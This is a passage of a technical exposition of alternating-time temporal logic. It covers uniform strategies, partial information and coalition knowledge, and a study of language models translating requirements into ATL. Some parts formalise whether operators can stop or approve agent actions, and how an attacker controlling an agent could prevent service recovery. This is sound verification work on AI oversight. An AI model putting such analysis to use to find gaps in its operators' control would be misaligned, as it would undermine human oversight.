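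⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(¬harm → ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ ¬harm U (stopped ∧ ¬harm))

The formula means that as long as no harm has occurred, the operator can stop the agents before any occurs. It is false if a running agent ever has an action that causes harm in one step, whatever the operator does in that step. For an agent that can delete a database with a single command, a stop button is therefore not enough, but an approval step can satisfy the formula because the command then has no effect until the operator agrees.

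### "Cannot force" and "will not happen"

A limit on A's power still allows the bad outcome to happen by accident or with other agents' help. In the repair example, T cannot force the service into down because D can always choose the right fix, so ¬⟨⟨T⟩⟩F down is true in q0. Yet four of the eight paths end in down. Similarly, a coding agent that needs a person's approval for every deletion cannot force a deletion, even if that person approves every request without reading it.

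If the agents take turns, as in the repair example, the others can prevent any bad outcome that A cannot force. This is not true in general, as the matching game in the previous section showed. The same problem arises when two maintenance agents each restart one of two servers and neither sees the other's choice in time. If both restart the same server, it crashes for good.

| | Agent 2 restarts server A | Agent 2 restarts server B |
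|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 restarts server A** | crash | no crash |
| **Agent 1 restarts server B** | no crash | crash |

Neither agent alone can force a crash or prevent one, so ¬⟨⟨1⟩⟩F crash is true and ⟨⟨2⟩⟩G ¬crash is false. Each agent satisfies the limit on power, but a crash can still occur if their actions happen to combine badly.

Alur and colleagues define a separate operator for such limits. The formula ⟦A⟧ψ is short for ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩¬ψ and means that A cannot avoid ψ, so ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F bad is the same as ⟦A⟧G ¬bad. The introduction to their article equates ⟦a⟧Gφ with ⟨⟨everyone but a⟩⟩Gφ, which means that the others can keep φ true, but the two are equivalent only if the agents take turns. The formal definition uses the negation, so it also covers games with simultaneous moves, such as the one above.

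"A must not cause a bad outcome" could therefore mean at least three things. In this table, each formula implies the ones below it:

| Formula | Meaning | Repair example (A is T, bad is down) | Two servers (A is agent 1, bad is a crash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬bad | it never happens | false | false |
| ⟨⟨others⟩⟩G ¬bad | the others can prevent it | true | false |
| ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F bad | A cannot force it | true | true |

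The last two formulas can have the same truth value even when agents move simultaneously. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021), in *From Local to Global Determinacy in Concurrent Graph Games*, study the table of next states that two players face at each step. They call a table determined if, however its entries are divided into wins for one player and wins for the other, one of them has an action that guarantees a win. The table for the two servers is not determined, but a table for two-key approval is, because either player can block a change that needs both to approve it. Bordais and colleagues proved that if every table in a game without randomness is determined, one of the players has a winning strategy for the whole game. A modeller can therefore check for undetermined tables one step at a time, treating A as one player and everyone else as the other.

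Limits on single agents also do not carry over to groups. The two maintenance agents can force a crash together even if neither can alone. Ruling out collusion therefore requires checking coalitions. A larger coalition can do whatever a smaller one inside it can, so only the largest coalitions that should be unable to force the outcome need checking.

### Repeated attempts and chance

Standard ATL strategies are deterministic, so a limit on power can look much safer than it is. *With a little help from your friends* (van den Bos and Stoelinga, 2023) describes a game in which two players repeatedly choose heads or tails, and player 1 wins once their choices match. No deterministic strategy guarantees a win for player 1, because player 2 might choose the other side every time. But if player 1 flips a coin in each round, it wins with probability 1, whatever strategy player 2 follows. The chance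 that it has not won after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024.

Suppose a match causes a crash. The formula ¬⟨⟨1⟩⟩F crash is true, yet agent 1 can make a crash practically certain by acting at random. Plain ATL cannot express such probabilities, but probabilistic variants of it can.

### Outsiders as adversaries

In coalition formulas, the members of the coalition cooperate and all other agents compete with them, as Léveillé (2025) explains in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*. A guarantee therefore still holds if a supplier replaces an agent outside the coalition or an attacker takes one over, as long as the model of the system includes everything that agent can then do. But a single obstructive behaviour, however unlikely, is enough to make an ability claim false.

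The same problem arises in program synthesis, where an algorithm builds a system from its specification. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) object that the usual method returns only "unrealizable" if some behaviour of the environment rules out success. They would prefer a system that reaches its goal whenever the environment allows it.

To remedy this, a specification can assume that the outsiders behave reasonably, for example with the ATL∗ formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(assumption → goal), but A can then satisfy the formula by making the assumption false. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and then injures a player.

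Their technical example fits a customer support agent. The agent must answer each request in the next step, on the assumption that customers will keep sending requests forever but never send a new one before the agent has answered the last. An agent that never answers meets this specification, because its customers must either send another request before getting an answer or stop sending requests, and both violate the assumption.

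One safeguard is to check that the outsiders can make the assumption true whatever A does, which in ATL∗ is ⟨⟨others⟩⟩ assumption. The support example fails this check because customers cannot keep sending requests in the assumed way if nobody answers. Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong, so it may also rule out harmless specifications.

Another approach measures how much help a coalition needs. In the games of van den Bos and Stoelinga, a player may use a "Joker", which lets it choose its opponent's action as well as its own. Their algorithm finds a strategy that needs as few Jokers as possible in the worst case. In the repair example, T needs one Joker, to make D apply the right fix, while D needs none. This is more informative than knowing only that ⟨⟨T⟩⟩F ok is false. Van den Bos and Stoelinga also used such strategies to generate software tests, which reached their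 goals more often and in fewer steps than random tests in four groups of case studies.

### Costs and motives

Plain ATL has no measure of the resources an action uses. *Coalition Obstruction Temporal Logic* (2025) adds one for computer security, where defenders use resources to temporarily disable some of the attackers' possible moves. A formula with bound n is true if a coalition of defenders can reach its goal without using more than n in any single step. Model checking still takes only polynomial time. The bound does not limit total use across steps, but the modeller can do so by making the remaining budget part of the state, which increases the number of states.

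ATL also doesn't describe what agents want, so a true claim about what they can do gives no reason to expect that they will do it. In the contract-signing protocol, fairness means that Alice gets a signed contract if and only if Bob does. A trusted third party can ensure this, but suppose it might stop the protocol. Bob can still guarantee fairness by sending his signed contract as soon as he receives Alice's signature, but Alice cannot guarantee it alone. *On Defendability of Security Properties* therefore lists two coalitions that can ensure fairness, {Bob} and {third party}. Bob's ability does not help Alice if he would rather keep her signature and send nothing.

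Li and colleagues add preferences to the model and introduce an operator for what a coalition can guarantee using rational strategies. They call a strategy irrational if the agent has another that leads to a strictly better result against every behaviour of the others. At the intersection, crossing is the best outcome for each vehicle and crashing the worst. Once one vehicle has crossed, the other can still wait forever, but doing so is irrational because it could cross instead.

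This is a weak notion of rationality, and it applies only to members of the coalition. Outsiders may still do anything, even act against their own interests. Rational verification checks whether a requirement holds when the agents' strategies form an equilibrium, for example one where no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. According to Li and colleagues, key problems in rational verification are complete for doubly exponential time, as is model checking for ATL∗. Both approaches require someone to specify the agents' preferences.

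### From English to formulas

Translating a requirement into a formula can introduce mistakes, and English often leaves open who has an ability. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models do this translation. Two experts wrote 1,100 English requirements with matching ATL or ATL∗ formulas, and three annotators checked them. Many of the requirements are deliberately difficult; for instance, some omit a repeated phrase or name the agent only at the end. The test used 218 of the requirements.

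| Model | Correct without examples in the prompt | Correct with examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61% | 84% |
| Qwen-Coder-7B, before fine-tuning | 30% | 46% |
| Qwen-Coder-7B, after fine-tuning | 84% | 84% |

Fine-tuning on 765 of the requirements brought a small model to about the level of the best large one. The difference between 84% and 86% is within the margin of error. A company can run the small model on its own computers and keep its requirements confidential. The newest translator tested was the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, so later models may do better.

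Before fine-tuning, the small models often produced malformed formulas or wrote CTL's "on all paths" instead of a coalition. The remaining errors after fine-tuning were mostly about who can do what. Given a sentence that began with "it" and named the badge reader only at the end, GPT-5.4, prompted without examples, gave the ability to a coalition called "It". Models also sometimes dropped or added a negation. The position of the negation matters too. "The agent cannot reach the goal" is ¬⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F goal, while ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F ¬goal means that the agent can make the goal false at some point.

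The hardest sentences to translate were ones like "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area". This can mean that each rover can guarantee it alone or that the rovers can guarantee it as a group. A translation counted as correct only if it gave both readings. On the 31 sentences of this kind, the two large models and the four fine-tuned small ones scored between 27% and 68%, compared with 85% to 88% on the rest. The choice of reading can reverse the result of a check. In the repair example, "T and D can restore the service" is true if it means ⟨⟨T, D⟩⟩F ok and false if it means ⟨⟨T⟩⟩F ok ∧ ⟨⟨D⟩⟩F ok.

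The scores are uncertain. A correct translation may name propositions differently from the reference, so Aruta and colleagues had language models judge any answer that did not match it exactly. The percentages above use Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, which agreed with human experts in 82% of 598 cases, more than any other judge. Averaged over six judges, GPT-5.4 with examples scores only 68% and the fine-tuned Qwen model 73%. The strictest judges often rejected answers merely because a proposition had a slightly different name.

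Aruta and colleagues connected their translator to VITAMIN, an existing model checker that rejects malformed formulas but cannot detect well-formed ones that express the wrong requirement. One test sentence required a help desk to keep a request pending until somebody supplied a missing detail. The fine-tuned Qwen model swapped the two sides of every "until" in its translation. By the truth clause for U, the swapped condition is true as soon as the request is pending, even if the help desk drops the request in the next step and nobody ever supplies the detail. All six judges rejected the translation, but the two human experts who audited it agreed after discussion to accept it.

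## What changes when agents see only part of the state?

The result that D alone can guarantee the repair relies on a strategy that depends on the fault. A repair agent that receives only the flag cannot follow this strategy. The definition of a strategy is mistaken because it lets an agent's action depend on any fact about the global state. To correct it, the model must record which states each agent can tell apart, and an agent's strategy must not depend on differences it cannot see.

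### Observations and uniform strategies

Logicians write q ∼ₐ q′ if agent a cannot tell state q from state q′. This indistinguishability relation groups together the states that look alike to the agent. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) instead starts by giving each agent an observation in every state, and two states are indistinguishable to an agent if its observations in them are the same. Perfect information is the special case in which every group contains a single state.

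In the repair example, suppose that T sees everything, while D sees only the flag and the final result. D's groups are then:

- no flag yet: q0, s1, s2
- flag 1: t11, t21
- flag 2: t12, t22
- service restored: ok
- service lost: down

An agent must have the same available actions in every state of a group, since otherwise it could work out the state from its list of options. D's groups meet this condition because waiting is D's only action in the first group, and D has the same two fixes in all four t-states.

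A uniform strategy prescribes the same action in situations that the agent cannot tell apart. These situations are states for a memoryless strategy and histories for a strategy with perfect recall. Two histories look alike to an agent if they have the same length and their states look alike to it at every position. An agent with perfect recall therefore always knows how many steps have passed. If T could delay its flag, for example, it could tell D the fault by how long it waited.

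The truth clauses from the second section stay the same, except that the joint strategy must now be uniform, meaning that each member's moves can depend only on that member's own observations. D cannot use T's knowledge of the fault unless T passes it on through a move in the model, such as raising a flag.

### The repair example when D sees only the flag

D has to choose one of two fixes for each of two flags, so it has four uniform strategies. Each of them fails from q0:

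- If D always applies fix 1, the service goes down whenever fault 2 occurs.
- If D always applies fix 2, the service goes down whenever fault 1 occurs.
- If D applies the fix with the same number as the flag, the service goes down whenever the flag doesn't match the fault.
- If D applies the fix with the other number, the service goes down whenever the flag matches the fault.

Perfect recall would not help, because D sees nothing before the flag that depends on the fault. So ⟨⟨D⟩⟩F ok is false in q0.

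T also has four strategies, since it chooses one of two flags for each of two faults. Together T and D have 16 joint strategies. This table shows which faults each of them repairs:

| T's flag | D: always fix 1 | D: always fix 2 | D: same number as the flag | D: other number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always flag 1 | fault 1 | fault 2 | fault 1 | fault 2 |
| always flag 2 | fault 1 | fault 2 | fault 2 | fault 1 |
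| same number as the fault | fault 1 | fault 2 | both | neither |
| other number | fault 1 | fault 2 | neither | both |

Exactly two joint strategies repair both faults, so ⟨⟨T, D⟩⟩F ok is true in q0. In each strategy, T's flag indicates which fault is present, and D interprets it correctly. So T is necessary after all, and T and D must agree on what its flags mean. The formula requires only that a successful joint strategy exists. It doesn't specify how T and D settle on the same one.

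With partial information, the game is also no longer determined, even though the agents take turns. D cannot guarantee ok, but E and T together cannot prevent it either, because D might happen to apply the right fix.

### Memory and the disappearing flag

The usual classification of strategies by information and recall goes back to Schobbens's *Alternating-time logic with imperfect recall* (2004). I stands for perfect information and i for imperfect information, while R stands for perfect recall and r for no recall beyond the current state. The original semantics of ATL uses IR strategies.

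As the second section showed, choosing R or r doesn't change which ATL formulas are true under perfect information. But an agent with partial information may have seen something earlier that it can no longer see.

To show this, suppose the flag disappears before D acts, as a message can drop out of a language model's context. This adds two states, u1 (fault 1, no flag) and u2 (fault 2, no flag). In the four t-states, D now sees the flag but can only wait. The system then moves from t11 and t12 to u1, and from t21 and t22 to u2. In u1 and u2, D applies a fix, with the same results as before, but it cannot tell the two states apart.

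Without memory, D has only two uniform strategies, fix 1 and fix 2. Combined with T's four strategies, this gives eight joint strategies, and each leaves at least one fault unrepaired. With perfect recall, D can base its choice on the flag it saw one step earlier, so it again has four strategies, and two of the 16 joint strategies succeed. One bit of memory that records the flag is enough for this instead of perfect recall.

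| Type | The action may depend on | D alone | T and D | T and D, disappearing flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ir | the current state | can | can | can |
| IR | all states so far | can | can | can |
| ir | the current observation | cannot | can | cannot |
| iR | all observations so far | cannot | can | can |

Real agents usually remember something but not everything. Schobbens studied a version of ATL in which each agent has a given memory, and called it "rather realistic". A modeller can get the same effect by including an agent's memory in the state. In the variant, this would mean replacing u1 and u2 with four states that also record D's bit, which D can observe. A memoryless strategy in the larger model is then the same as a strategy with one bit of memory in the smaller one.

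If the modeller leaves out this information, type r can assume implausibly forgetful agents. Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2016), in *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, found this problem in two games often used to test verification programs. The states of these games omit some of the coalition's own earlier moves, so one step before winning, the players still have to allow for positions that their strategy could never have led to. Jamroga and colleagues object that one usually does not want to assume agents forget what they did a few steps ago.

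### Two early approaches

Alur and colleagues already discussed incomplete information in the last part of their 2002 article. In their version, each player observes some of the propositions and its strategy depends on the history of these observations, so the strategies are of type iR. The article considers only systems where the players take turns.

They also restrict the formulas. They think it makes no sense to require a player to reach p if it can't see whether p is true, so every member of a coalition must be able to observe all the propositions in the coalition's goal. If the goal mentions another coalition, each member must also be able to observe whatever that coalition's members can. For example, ⟨⟨D⟩⟩F⟨⟨T⟩⟩X flag1 is not allowed if T observes the fault and D does not.

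This restriction is stricter than a guarantee requires. If D could not see the service's status and never learned whether its fix had worked, T and D could still guarantee the repair with the same two joint strategies. D would need to see the result only if it had to act on it, for instance by trying the other fix after a failure. The definitions Bulling and Jamroga use do not include this restriction.

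Alur and colleagues also require that a player's move change only propositions the player can observe, and that it not depend on propositions the player cannot observe. This excludes the repair example as it stands, because the effect of D's fix depends on the hidden fault. The example would need an extra state after each fix, from which the environment brings about the result.

Alternating-time temporal epistemic logic (ATEL), which Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge proposed in 2002, added indistinguishability relations to the model and a knowledge operator to the language. The formula Kₐφ ("a knows that φ") is true in a state if φ is true in all states that look the same to a. However, ATEL left the definition of a strategy unchanged, so agents could still choose different actions in states that looked the same to them.

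In *Some Remarks on Alternating Temporal Epistemic Logic*, Jamroga (2003) showed the consequences with a card game. The deck has an ace, a king and a queen. The ace beats the king, the king beats the queen, and the queen beats the ace. Two players receive one card each, and the first player may then keep its card or trade it for the one left in the deck. If the first player has the ace, it should keep the card when the other player has the king and trade when the other player has the queen, but it cannot see the other player's card. The same problem arises if it has the king or the queen.

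In ATEL, the formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F win is still true before the deal, because some function from states to actions picks the right move every time. Adding a knowledge operator does not help, because such a function exists in every state the player considers possible, so K₁⟨⟨1⟩⟩F win is also true. Jamroga's remedy was to allow only uniform strategies, which makes ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F win false before the deal.

Jamroga noted in the same paper that a second problem remained. ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F win becomes true as soon as the dealer has handed out the cards. For example, if the player has the ace and the opponent has the king, the strategy "always keep" is uniform and wins from this state. So the player has no winning strategy before the deal but is certain to have one after it, even though it still won't know what to do.

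### Having a winning strategy and knowing which one it is

D is in the same position in t11, where fault 1 has occurred and T has raised flag 1. The strategy "always apply fix 1" is uniform and restores the service from this state. But D cannot tell t11 from t21, where the same strategy brings the service down. Whether D "can" restore the service in t11 depends on which states the strategy has to succeed from:

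- A coalition has objective ability if it has a uniform joint strategy that succeeds from the actual state. D has this in t11.
- A coalition has subjective ability if it has a single uniform joint strategy that succeeds from every state it considers possible. D lacks this in t11, because fix 1 fails in t21 and fix 2 fails in t11.

Under the usual definition, a coalition with several members has subjective ability if some joint strategy succeeds from every state that at least one member cannot rule out. In q0, D cannot rule out s1 or s2. Both winning joint strategies also succeed from those two states, so T and D have subjective as well as objective ability in q0.

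Jamroga (2004), in *Using Multiple Models of Reality*, distinguishes four levels of having a strategy, which Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici, in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, also use to sort the various definitions in the literature:

1. Some strategy succeeds from the actual state, although the agent might need lucky guesses to follow it.
2. Some uniform strategy succeeds from the actual state.
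3. The agent knows that some uniform strategy succeeds, but not necessarily which one.
4. The agent knows of a particular uniform strategy that it succeeds.

Objective ability is level 2 and subjective ability is level 4. Philosophers call level 3 having a strategy *de dicto* and level 4 having one *de re*. D reaches level 3 in t11. It knows that one of its two fixes will work, since this is true in both t11 and t21, but it doesn't know which. D reaches only level 1 in q0.

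Bulling and Jamroga give an example of an agent that reaches level 2 but not level 3. They return to the two robots that push a carriage around a circular track, but now Robot 1 cannot tell position 0 from position 2. The carriage is at position 0, and Robot 1 must keep it away from position 2 forever. It can do so with a uniform strategy, by pushing at positions 0 and 2 and waiting at position 1. However, Robot 1 cannot rule out that the carriage is already at position 2, so it does not know that the goal is achievable. Robot 1 also can no longer keep the carriage away from position 1, because its strategy from the first section prescribes different actions at positions 0 and 2.

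Whether to use objective or subjective ability depends on who chooses the strategy. Objective ability fits a machine that runs a program supplied by someone who knows more than it does. Bulling and Jamroga give the example of rubbish-collecting robots that run the manufacturer's program. Similarly, in t11, an engineer who had read the logs could tell D to apply fix 1. Subjective ability fits an agent that has to work out for itself what to do. Jamroga and colleagues compare it to poker or bridge, where a player wants a strategy that wins against every hand the opponents might hold.

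At the start of a run, subjective and objective ability coincide if every member of the coalition can identify the starting state and the goal contains no further coalition operators. One can also turn a question about subjective ability into one about objective ability. For D in t11, one would add a new starting state from which an outsider moves to either t11 or t21. D has objective ability to restore the service from the new state exactly if it has subjective ability to do so in t11.

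### What carries over from perfect information

The results of the second section are not useless for agents with partial information. Let ψ be a goal that contains no coalition operator, such as F ok. If ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true in a state q under partial information, then it is also true in q under perfect information. The proof takes four steps:

1. Since ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true under partial information, A has a uniform joint strategy σ_A that makes ψ true on all the paths that count.
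2. A may also use σ_A under perfect information, which only removes the requirement that strategies be uniform.
3. Under perfect information, the paths that count are those in out(q, σ_A). For objective ability they are exactly the same. For subjective ability, σ_A also had to succeed on paths from other states, but the paths from q were among those it had to succeed on, because A always considers the actual state possible.
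4. What the agents can see makes no difference to whether a given path satisfies ψ. So σ_A still succeeds.

The third step also shows that subjective ability implies objective ability. A coalition can also do with perfect recall whatever it can do without memory. If two histories look alike to an agent, their last states also look alike, so a uniform memoryless strategy remains uniform as a strategy with recall.

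So if A cannot do something with perfect information, it also cannot do it with partial information, but if A can do it with perfect information, it may not be able to with partial information. In the repair example, T alone cannot guarantee ok under perfect information, so it cannot do so under partial information either. D can guarantee ok under perfect information, but may not be able to when it sees only flags. Similarly, any budget smaller than those ATL∗AS computed for its two automated defenders is also too small for real defenders, but the computed budgets may not be enough for them.

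Jamroga and colleagues use this result as a quick test before they attempt the much harder exact computation. For subjective ability, they make the test stricter by requiring that A be able to reach its goal under perfect information from every state its members consider possible. This stricter test detects Robot 1's problem, since no strategy can keep the carriage away from position 2 if it is already there. It does not detect D's problem in t11, because with perfect information D could restore the service from both t11 and t21.

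### Negation reverses the direction

The formula ¬⟨⟨D⟩⟩F ok behaves in the opposite way, since it is false in q0 under perfect information and true under partial information. Requirements that deny an agent some power, such as "the coding agent cannot delete the database", have the same negated form. If such a requirement holds when the agent sees everything, it also holds when the agent sees less. A failure under perfect information may be a false alarm, because the requirement may still hold when the agent sees less.

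In a voting example that both Jamroga and colleagues and Bulling and colleagues use, a voter chooses between two candidates and may then give a coercer proof of her vote. The coercer then either punishes her or leaves her alone. Suppose he can learn her vote only from this proof. He can still guarantee that she either votes for his candidate or is punished, by punishing her unless she proves she obeyed. But he can't guarantee that he punishes her if and only if she disobeys, because if she shows no proof, he has to treat both votes alike. With perfect information he could guarantee this too, so a model checker that assumes perfect information would report that a secret ballot protects voters no better than a public one.

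The answer to the sabotage question from the repair example also changes. Under perfect information, an attacker who controls D can keep the service from ever recovering. If the attacker sees only the flag, each of D's four strategies restores the service for two of the four combinations of fault and flag, so ⟨⟨D⟩⟩G ¬ok is false in q0. But an attacker who could also read T's error logs could again prevent recovery, so perfect information is the cautious assumption when checking limits on an attacker's power.

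A negation inside a formula can have the same effect. The formula ⟨⟨E⟩⟩X¬⟨⟨D⟩⟩F ok means that E can ensure that, in the next state, D cannot restore the service. In q0 this is false under perfect information but true with subjective ability, because D does not know what to do in s1 or s2. So a group can gain an ability when agents lose information, if that ability is to take an ability away from someone else.

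In general, whether truth carries over between partial and perfect information depends on how many negations surround each coalition operator, counting the implicit one on the left side of every "if ... then". If the number is even for every operator, truth under partial information implies truth under perfect information. If it is odd for every operator, truth under perfect information implies truth under partial information. If a formula contains both kinds of operator, its truth value under perfect information may not determine its truth value under partial information. Jamroga and colleagues handle such formulas by computing an upper and a lower bound for each part and swapping the two at every negation. Perfect information gives the upper bound, but a useful lower bound is harder to find.

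### Nested abilities

The implication from partial to perfect information still holds for nested abilities without negation, since the argument applies to the innermost ability first and then outwards. Under perfect information, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ is equivalent to φ ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ, which links a long-term plan to its individual steps, but this equivalence fails under partial information.

With objective ability, this equivalence fails for D in q0. After fault 1 the strategy "always apply fix 1" succeeds, and after fault 2 "always apply fix 2" does, so ⟨⟨D⟩⟩F ok is true in both s1 and s2. Hence ⟨⟨D⟩⟩X⟨⟨D⟩⟩F ok is true in q0. But ⟨⟨D⟩⟩F ok is false there, because no uniform strategy applies fix 1 after fault 1 and fix 2 after fault 2. Bulling and Jamroga prove the general point with a similar example, in which a rubber duck is hidden in one of two cells and a man has to shoot at the right one. A specification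 written in stages can therefore be true even though the agent has no single plan that covers all the stages.

With subjective ability, the equivalence fails in the other direction. In s1, T and D have a joint strategy that they know will succeed. If they follow it and T raises flag 1, they reach t11, where ⟨⟨T, D⟩⟩F ok is false because D cannot rule out t21, where it would need the other fix. D could rule out t21 if it took into account that T is following the plan, because T would then never raise flag 1 for fault 2. But the inner formula is evaluated with all strategies open again, so D can no longer infer the fault from the flag.

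This affects requirements like those in the previous section. The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(¬down → ⟨⟨T, D⟩⟩F ok) means that T and D can restore the service as long as they have not lost it. Under subjective ability, this formula is false in q0, even though T and D have a strategy that is certain to work.

Even agents with perfect recall lose their earlier observations when a nested strategic formula is evaluated. Bulling and colleagues illustrate this with a shell game. A shuffler puts a ball into one of two open shells while a guesser watches, then closes both shells, and the guesser has to pick the one with the ball. The guesser can guarantee a win from the start by remembering where the ball went. Yet the formula ⟨⟨shuffler⟩⟩F¬⟨⟨guesser⟩⟩F win is also true at the start, which means the shuffler can bring about a state where the guesser can't guarantee a win. The inner formula is evaluated as if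 the game had begun with the shells closed, so the guesser doesn't know where the ball is.

Bulling and colleagues propose a semantics with "truly perfect recall", which evaluates formulas after a history and lets agents keep their observations when a new game starts. They prove that it agrees with the standard semantics under perfect information and for objective ability, but not for subjective ability. The new semantics solves the problem in the shell game, because the guesser has seen the ball. It doesn't solve D's problem in t11, because D has observed exactly what it would have observed in t21. D would also have to remember the plan and trust T to follow it.

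### What the outsiders know

Only coalition members need uniform strategies. He and colleagues note that the agents outside the coalition "remain unrestricted", so a guarantee must hold even on paths where those agents act as if they had information they lack. In the repair example, D alone must handle every combination of fault and flag, regardless of what E and T can see.

If the outsiders have perfect recall, restricting them to uniform strategies would not change what the group can guarantee. A guarantee has to hold on every possible path, and outsiders who see nothing can still produce any one of these paths by happening to take the right actions at the right time. The restriction would matter for memoryless outsiders. A program that always reacts in the same way to the same input cannot produce a path on which it reacts differently the second time, but ATL still requires the guarantee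 to hold on that path.

Keeping a secret from outsiders therefore does not expand what a coalition can guarantee. Suppose a security agent sets a four-digit code for a vault that locks permanently after one wrong attempt. The formula ⟨⟨security⟩⟩G ¬open is false, because on one path the attacker guesses the code. A formula that expresses the protection secrecy provides must have the attacker as its coalition. Before the security agent has set the code, ¬⟨⟨attacker⟩⟩F open is true, since no single guess works against every code.

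Once the code is set to 4711, whether the attacker can open the vault depends on the notion of ability. The attacker has the objective ability, because the uniform strategy "enter 4711" opens the vault. It lacks the subjective ability, because its strategy would also have to work for all the other possible codes. Suppose a specification requires that the attacker is never able to open the closed vault: ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(¬open → ¬⟨⟨attacker⟩⟩F open). Under objective ability this is false, however well the security agent keeps the code secret. Under subjective ability it is true, although the attacker may still open the vault with a lucky guess.

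## Must the members of a coalition know the plan and agree on it?

In the repair example, T and D have two joint strategies, or plans, that repair both faults. In the first plan, flag 1 stands for fault 1 and flag 2 for fault 2. The second plan swaps these meanings. If T follows the first plan and D the second, every repair fails. D would do better to ignore the flag and always apply fix 1, which at least repairs fault 1.

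The formula ⟨⟨T, D⟩⟩F ok is still true, because it doesn't specify how T and D settle on a plan. This omission is harmless if one engineer writes both agents' programs, but it matters if the agents come from different companies, or if each is a language model that has to work out for itself what a flag means.

### Three ways for a group to know something

Whether T and D can settle on a plan depends on what they know, and logicians distinguish three senses in which a group can know that φ is true:

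- **Everybody knows** φ if each member knows it. φ is then true in every state that at least one member cannot rule out.
- φ is **common knowledge** if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. To find the states that count, start from the actual state, add every state that some member cannot tell from it, then every state that some member cannot tell from one of those, and continue until nothing new appears.
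- φ is **distributed knowledge** if the members could work it out by pooling what they know. Only the states that no member can rule out count.

Each sense of group knowledge gives a test of ability, which a coalition passes if a single uniform joint strategy reaches the goal from every state the coalition considers possible in that sense. Distributed knowledge gives the easiest test because it leaves the fewest states possible, and common knowledge gives the hardest because it leaves the most. The test for "everybody knows" is subjective ability, as defined in the previous section.

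In t11 (fault 1, flag 1), T and D fail the tests for "everybody knows" and common knowledge because D cannot rule out t21, where D would need the other fix. They pass the test for distributed knowledge because T can rule out t21. In q0 they pass all three tests with either plan.

### Knowing that some plan works and knowing which one

In t11, D knows that one of its two fixes will work, but it doesn't know which. *A Normal Simulation of Coalition Logic and an Epistemic Extension*, by Broersen, Herzig and Troquard, explains the difference between knowing that some strategy will work and knowing which one will by the order of "every" and "some". "For every state the agent considers possible, some strategy works" allows a different strategy for each state, while "some strategy works for every state the agent considers possible" requires the same strategy to work in all of them.

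Their example is Ann, who is blind and cannot tell whether the light in her room is on. Pressing a button turns the light on if it is off and leaves it on otherwise. Ann therefore knows how to make sure the light will be on, even though she doesn't know whether it is on now. If the button toggled the light instead, she would know that either pressing it or leaving it alone would work, but not which.

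*A Logic of Knowledge and Strategies with Imperfect Information* (Belardinelli, 2015) expresses the difference by where it places the knowledge operator. In t11, K_D⟨⟨D⟩⟩F ok is true because D knows that it has a winning strategy, but ⟨⟨D⟩⟩K_D F ok is false because D has no strategy that it knows to be winning.

In *Constructive Knowledge*, Jamroga and Ågotnes solve the problem by evaluating formulas in sets of states rather than in single states. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true in a set if one uniform joint strategy makes ψ true from every state in the set. Ordinary knowledge checks the states that an agent considers possible one at a time, whereas their new operator, constructive knowledge, checks them all together. For D in t11, the separate checks succeed with fix 1 in t11 and fix 2 in t21, but the joint check fails. So D knows that it can restore the service but lacks constructive knowledge of how to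 do so. The advantage is that one language can express both kinds of knowledge. They show that this language is strictly more expressive than most earlier solutions and that model checking remains in the same complexity class.

### Choosing between plans that all work

Agents may know which plans work and still fail to choose the same one. Jamroga describes a game in which two agents each show one side of a coin and win if the sides match. It is common knowledge that "both heads" and "both tails" are winning plans, but the agents cannot be sure of winning unless they communicate. T and D have the same problem in q0.

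Jamroga and Wiebe van der Hoek therefore proposed in 2004 that a formula should also state who recognises the winning plan. In their logic, a coalition operator names one group that carries out the plan and another, possibly different, group that identifies it. Jamroga's thesis presents the idea in a chapter called "Agents that Know how to Play". Each version of the operator corresponds to a different way of organising a team:

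| Who recognises that the plan works | What the members still need |
|---|---|
| the members, as common knowledge | a rule, agreed at the start, for choosing between winning plans |
| each member separately | a way to find out whether the others recognise the same plan |
| the members together, as distributed knowledge | an exchange of information before they choose |
| a leader, who may be outside the coalition | instructions from the leader |
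| a "headquarters committee" | an exchange of information within the committee, and its instructions |

When the members have common knowledge that a plan works, Jamroga suggests that they rank all joint strategies at the start, for example alphabetically, and always use the highest-ranked one that wins. This works because every member checks the plans against the same states, so all members arrive at the same list of winning plans. If each member knows that a plan works but this is not common knowledge, the rule can fail because a member may not know which plans are on the others' lists.

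A leader can make up for missing knowledge, as T could in t11 by telling D to apply fix 1.

An agreement also gives the members information. If D knows that T follows the first plan, it can infer from flag 1 that fault 1 has occurred. Without this knowledge, it can infer nothing from the flag. *Knowledge-based strategies for multi-agent teams playing against Nature* (2022) includes the other agents' strategies among the things that agents may know and act on.

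### The case for requiring common knowledge

In *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information*, Belardinelli, Dima and colleagues (2020) count a coalition as able only if it is common knowledge that its joint strategy works. They argue for this with an example in which two agents want to meet. Agent 1 knows the season but not whether they are in Paris or London. Agent 2 knows the city but may not know the season. It is 3 pm Greenwich Mean Time. Agent 1 can go to the meeting now or in an hour, and agent 2 can go at 3 pm or 4 pm local time.

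| Situation | Local time now | Choices that lead to a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, winter | 4 pm | now and 4 pm |
| London, winter | 3 pm | now and 3 pm, or in an hour and 4 pm |
| London, summer | 4 pm | now and 4 pm |

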